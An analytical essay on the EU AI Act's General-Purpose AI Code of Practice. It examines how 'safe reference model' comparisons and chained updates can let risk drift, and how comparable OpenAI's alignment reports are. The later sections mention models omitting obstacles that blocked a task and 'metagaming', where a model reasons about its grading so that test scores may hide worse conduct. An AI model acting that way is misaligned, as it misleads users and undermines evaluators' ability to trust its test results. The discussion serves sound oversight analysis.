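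The code is voluntary. Developers who sign it can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. The code was published on July 10, 2025, and the Commission lists no amendments to it.

The legal duties behind the code became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra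 questions.

### Which models can serve as a reference

Before releasing a model, a developer who follows the chapter identifies its systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether it is acceptable. The risks always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too.

The exemption works separately for each risk. A *safe reference model* must meet three conditions:

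- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about it. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has its parameters and all the other information a full assessment would need.
- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think that its risk is unacceptable.

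A new model counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, for example in their tendencies or safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

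The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

If a model qualifies, the developer does not have to get an independent evaluation of that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, it can skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to assess the model and give the AI Office its justification for the comparison.

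This is a similarity criterion because the new model need not be derived from the reference model. A model trained from scratch could qualify, and so could one whose reference model comes from another company.

The benchmark condition suits dangerous capabilities, where a lower score is safer. If a developer applied it literally to how often an assistant declines to mislead, a model that had become less honest would pass. The developer would instead have to score how often the assistant gives misleading answers. Values fit better under the last condition, which explicitly covers "propensities". But that condition concerns known differences, and a developer won't know of a difference in a tendency it never tested.

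### Can a developer chain the exemption?

Suppose versions 0 to 3 of a model score 40, 42, 44 and 46 on a test of the ability to manipulate people, and a rise of up to 3 points is too small to increase the risk materially. Version 0 goes through the full assessment.

| Version | Score | Rise from previous version | Possible references | Smallest rise from a possible reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
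| 0 | 40 | – | none | – | full assessment |
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 2 | exemption |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 4 | full assessment |
| 3 | 46 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 | exemption |

Version 1 skipped part of the assessment, so it can't serve as the reference for version 2. The developer has to compare version 2 with version 0, and the rise in score is too large for version 2 to qualify. Once version 2 completes the full assessment, it becomes a reference, so version 3 qualifies. If each version could serve as the reference for the next without completing the full assessment, independent evaluators might never test anything after version 0, and version 20 would score 80.

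This reading depends on what counts as completing the full assessment. A developer could argue that version 1 completed everything the chapter required, which did not include the independent tests. But if a model loses its reference, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that an exempt model has not completed it. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the chapter by its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Chaining would defeat that aim, though the chapter does not expressly forbid it.

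The restriction doesn't cap the total rise. In version 2's full assessment, the developer judges whether the model's risk is acceptable, not how far the model has moved from version 0. It does this by comparing the model with "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The release therefore depends on an absolute limit, though the developer sets the tiers itself. The reference model only determines how much extra scrutiny the release gets.

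A developer can also choose whichever qualifying reference is most convenient. If version 4 scored 30 after better safety training, version 5 could still score 47 and qualify by comparison with version 2. Like the Baseline rule for medical software, this allows a developer to lose earlier gains. Models on the market before July 10, 2025 can serve as references without having had a full assessment. Developers of the newest frontier models gain little from this because those models are far more capable, but it may matter for smaller models.

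If version 2 later turns out to be unsafe, it stops being a reference, and the developer has six months to find another reference for version 3 or complete the work it skipped. Version 0 can't be that reference because version 3 scores 6 points higher.

At the present pace, a developer can release a new version well within six months. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But the developer's other duties continue in the meantime. A serious incident involving a similar model is a listed reason to reassess version 3, and the developer must restrict or withdraw version 3 if necessary to keep the risk acceptable. If chaining were allowed, losing one reference would undermine every later version.

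### Changes to a model already on the market

An update to a released model requires a new report when it materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risk, for example because further training has changed the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must complete the full assessment before releasing the updated model.

The chapter doesn't specify what to compare each update with. Since the reasons are in the last report, the natural comparison is with the model that report described. A developer who asked only whether the latest update was material would be using a stepwise test, and might never find a reason to write a new report.

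The six-monthly reports for a developer's most capable models provide some protection. A developer can skip a report if nothing has changed since the last one, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every risk. A model updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can be, could go through almost 900 versions between two reports. Each report must describe how the developer plans to change the model over the next six months, so the AI Office can compare those plans with the next report.

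Under a separate rule in the AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as one used to screen job applicants, needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This assessment is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. SpringLex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* reproduces most of the Act's definition.

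Under Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a change to a system that keeps learning after release, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. If the provider of a hiring tool documents that the tool's accuracy may vary between 88% and 94% as it learns, the tool can go through any number of updates within that range without a new assessment. The range works as a baseline test, much like the change plans that US regulators approve for medical devices.

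Unplanned changes are harder, because the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't mention the combined effect of several. If a requirement has an exact limit, a slow decline will eventually cross it, and the update that crosses it will be the substantial modification. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is vague enough for a sorites series, so a provider might be unable to identify any one update that affected compliance. Article 96 of the Act obliges the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rule. These could call for providers to add up changes since the last assessment, as the US guidance on device change plans does.

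*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed most of these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027. They will apply to systems built into regulated products from August 2028, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A substantial modification is mainly one that affects compliance with these requirements, so the rule on such modifications will have little practical effect until the requirements apply.

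### What OpenAI compares

OpenAI's recent reports compare each model's behavior mainly with that of its predecessor. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but on two tests it was more likely not to mention something that had prevented it from doing the task.

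This result is directly relevant to honesty, because leaving out an obstacle can mislead the user. The result is also mixed, like those of the updates that the Reset rule for medical software failed to catch. However, a single release isn't enough to tell whether a slow decline has begun.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to difficult requests, some from real use and some from testers trying to provoke failures, and refused fewer harmless ones. These two comparisons don't establish how GPT-6.2 Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can work that out only for tests on which all three models have published scores.

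For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI also uses an absolute limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The announcement also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. No later model can score above 100%, so ExploitBench can no longer measure growth in this ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on a similar test, ExploitGym, which leaves room for comparisons with its successors.

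Alignment tests also change for other reasons. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. A new test is useful because the model can't have been trained on it, but earlier models have no results on it. To compare GPT-6 Astra with a model from a year earlier, OpenAI would have to run the new test on the older model too.

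Even an unchanged test may not measure the same thing in two models. The system card discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. If a newer model metagames more often, its score could stay the same while its conduct outside tests gets worse. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, found that the card compared the two models' rates of metagaming on only three tests. The older model metagamed more often on two of them, so these figures don't show a general increase. But three tests are too few to rule one out, and a model may also recognize a test without writing that down. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

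### Adding a little to an accepted risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A comparative safety case argues that a new system is hardly more dangerous than one people already accept. It relies on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what exists without it.

The code's security rules exempt a model from the required protections against theft if a more capable model is free to download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little. But the exemption covers more models as downloadable ones improve, even if nobody decides that the higher level of risk is acceptable.

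Marginal risk can also build up between companies. Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 40 on a test of some dangerous capability, and each will release a model that scores up to 2 points above its rival's latest. If they take turns and go the full 2 points each time, the score reaches 60 after ten releases. Each developer could correctly argue that its release added little to what was already available. The scores rise because each company compares its model with its rival's, even though neither company's models descend from the other's.

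The total change is hard to see when developers measure from different starting points. One company may report a 2-point rise since last month's model, and another a 2-point rise since a model from two years ago. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Most of these evaluations concern ordinary public release. Special access for trusted users gets less consistent attention, although it can change the risk materially.

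The AI Office can't easily correct this, because the rules it enforces depend on definitions that developers partly write themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes this criticism. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The choice of reference version could be an entry in it, with the developer stating which model it used, how old that model was and why it chose it. Developers could still choose poorly, but readers would know whether "no material change" covered a week or a year.

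Developers can reply that comparing a new model with an old one becomes less informative as models become more capable. An old model that fails ten minutes into a long task never gets the chance to hide a problem that would have arisen in the tenth hour, so its clean record is due to inability rather than honesty. Matching the old model's rate can also be falsely reassuring if people rely on the new model far more. An assistant that misleads users in 4% of cases gives 40 misleading answers in 1,000 cases and 400 in 10,000.

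Developers also have a practical reason to compare a model with its immediate predecessor. Suppose version 12 of an assistant declines to mislead in 72% of cases and version 13 in 74%, while the minimum based on version 0 is 86%. Blocking version 13 would leave people using version 12, which is worse. This argument is sound, but it shows only that version 13 is better than version 12. A developer who had applied the minimum from the start would not have released version 12, and one who kept the earlier versions could bring back a better one.

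The objection to using an old model as the reference is strongest for capabilities that the old model lacked, and for those a developer can use an absolute limit instead. The objection is much weaker for tendencies that both models can show. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors can all answer a question about a drug's side effects, so a developer can count how often each misleads the user.

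When a developer has to retire a test, it can run its current model on both the old test and the new one so readers can connect the two sets of scores. But if each link introduces an error of up to 1 point, ten replacements could hide 10 points of drift. Running an archived copy of the first model on the newest test avoids those errors, if the old model can do the task.
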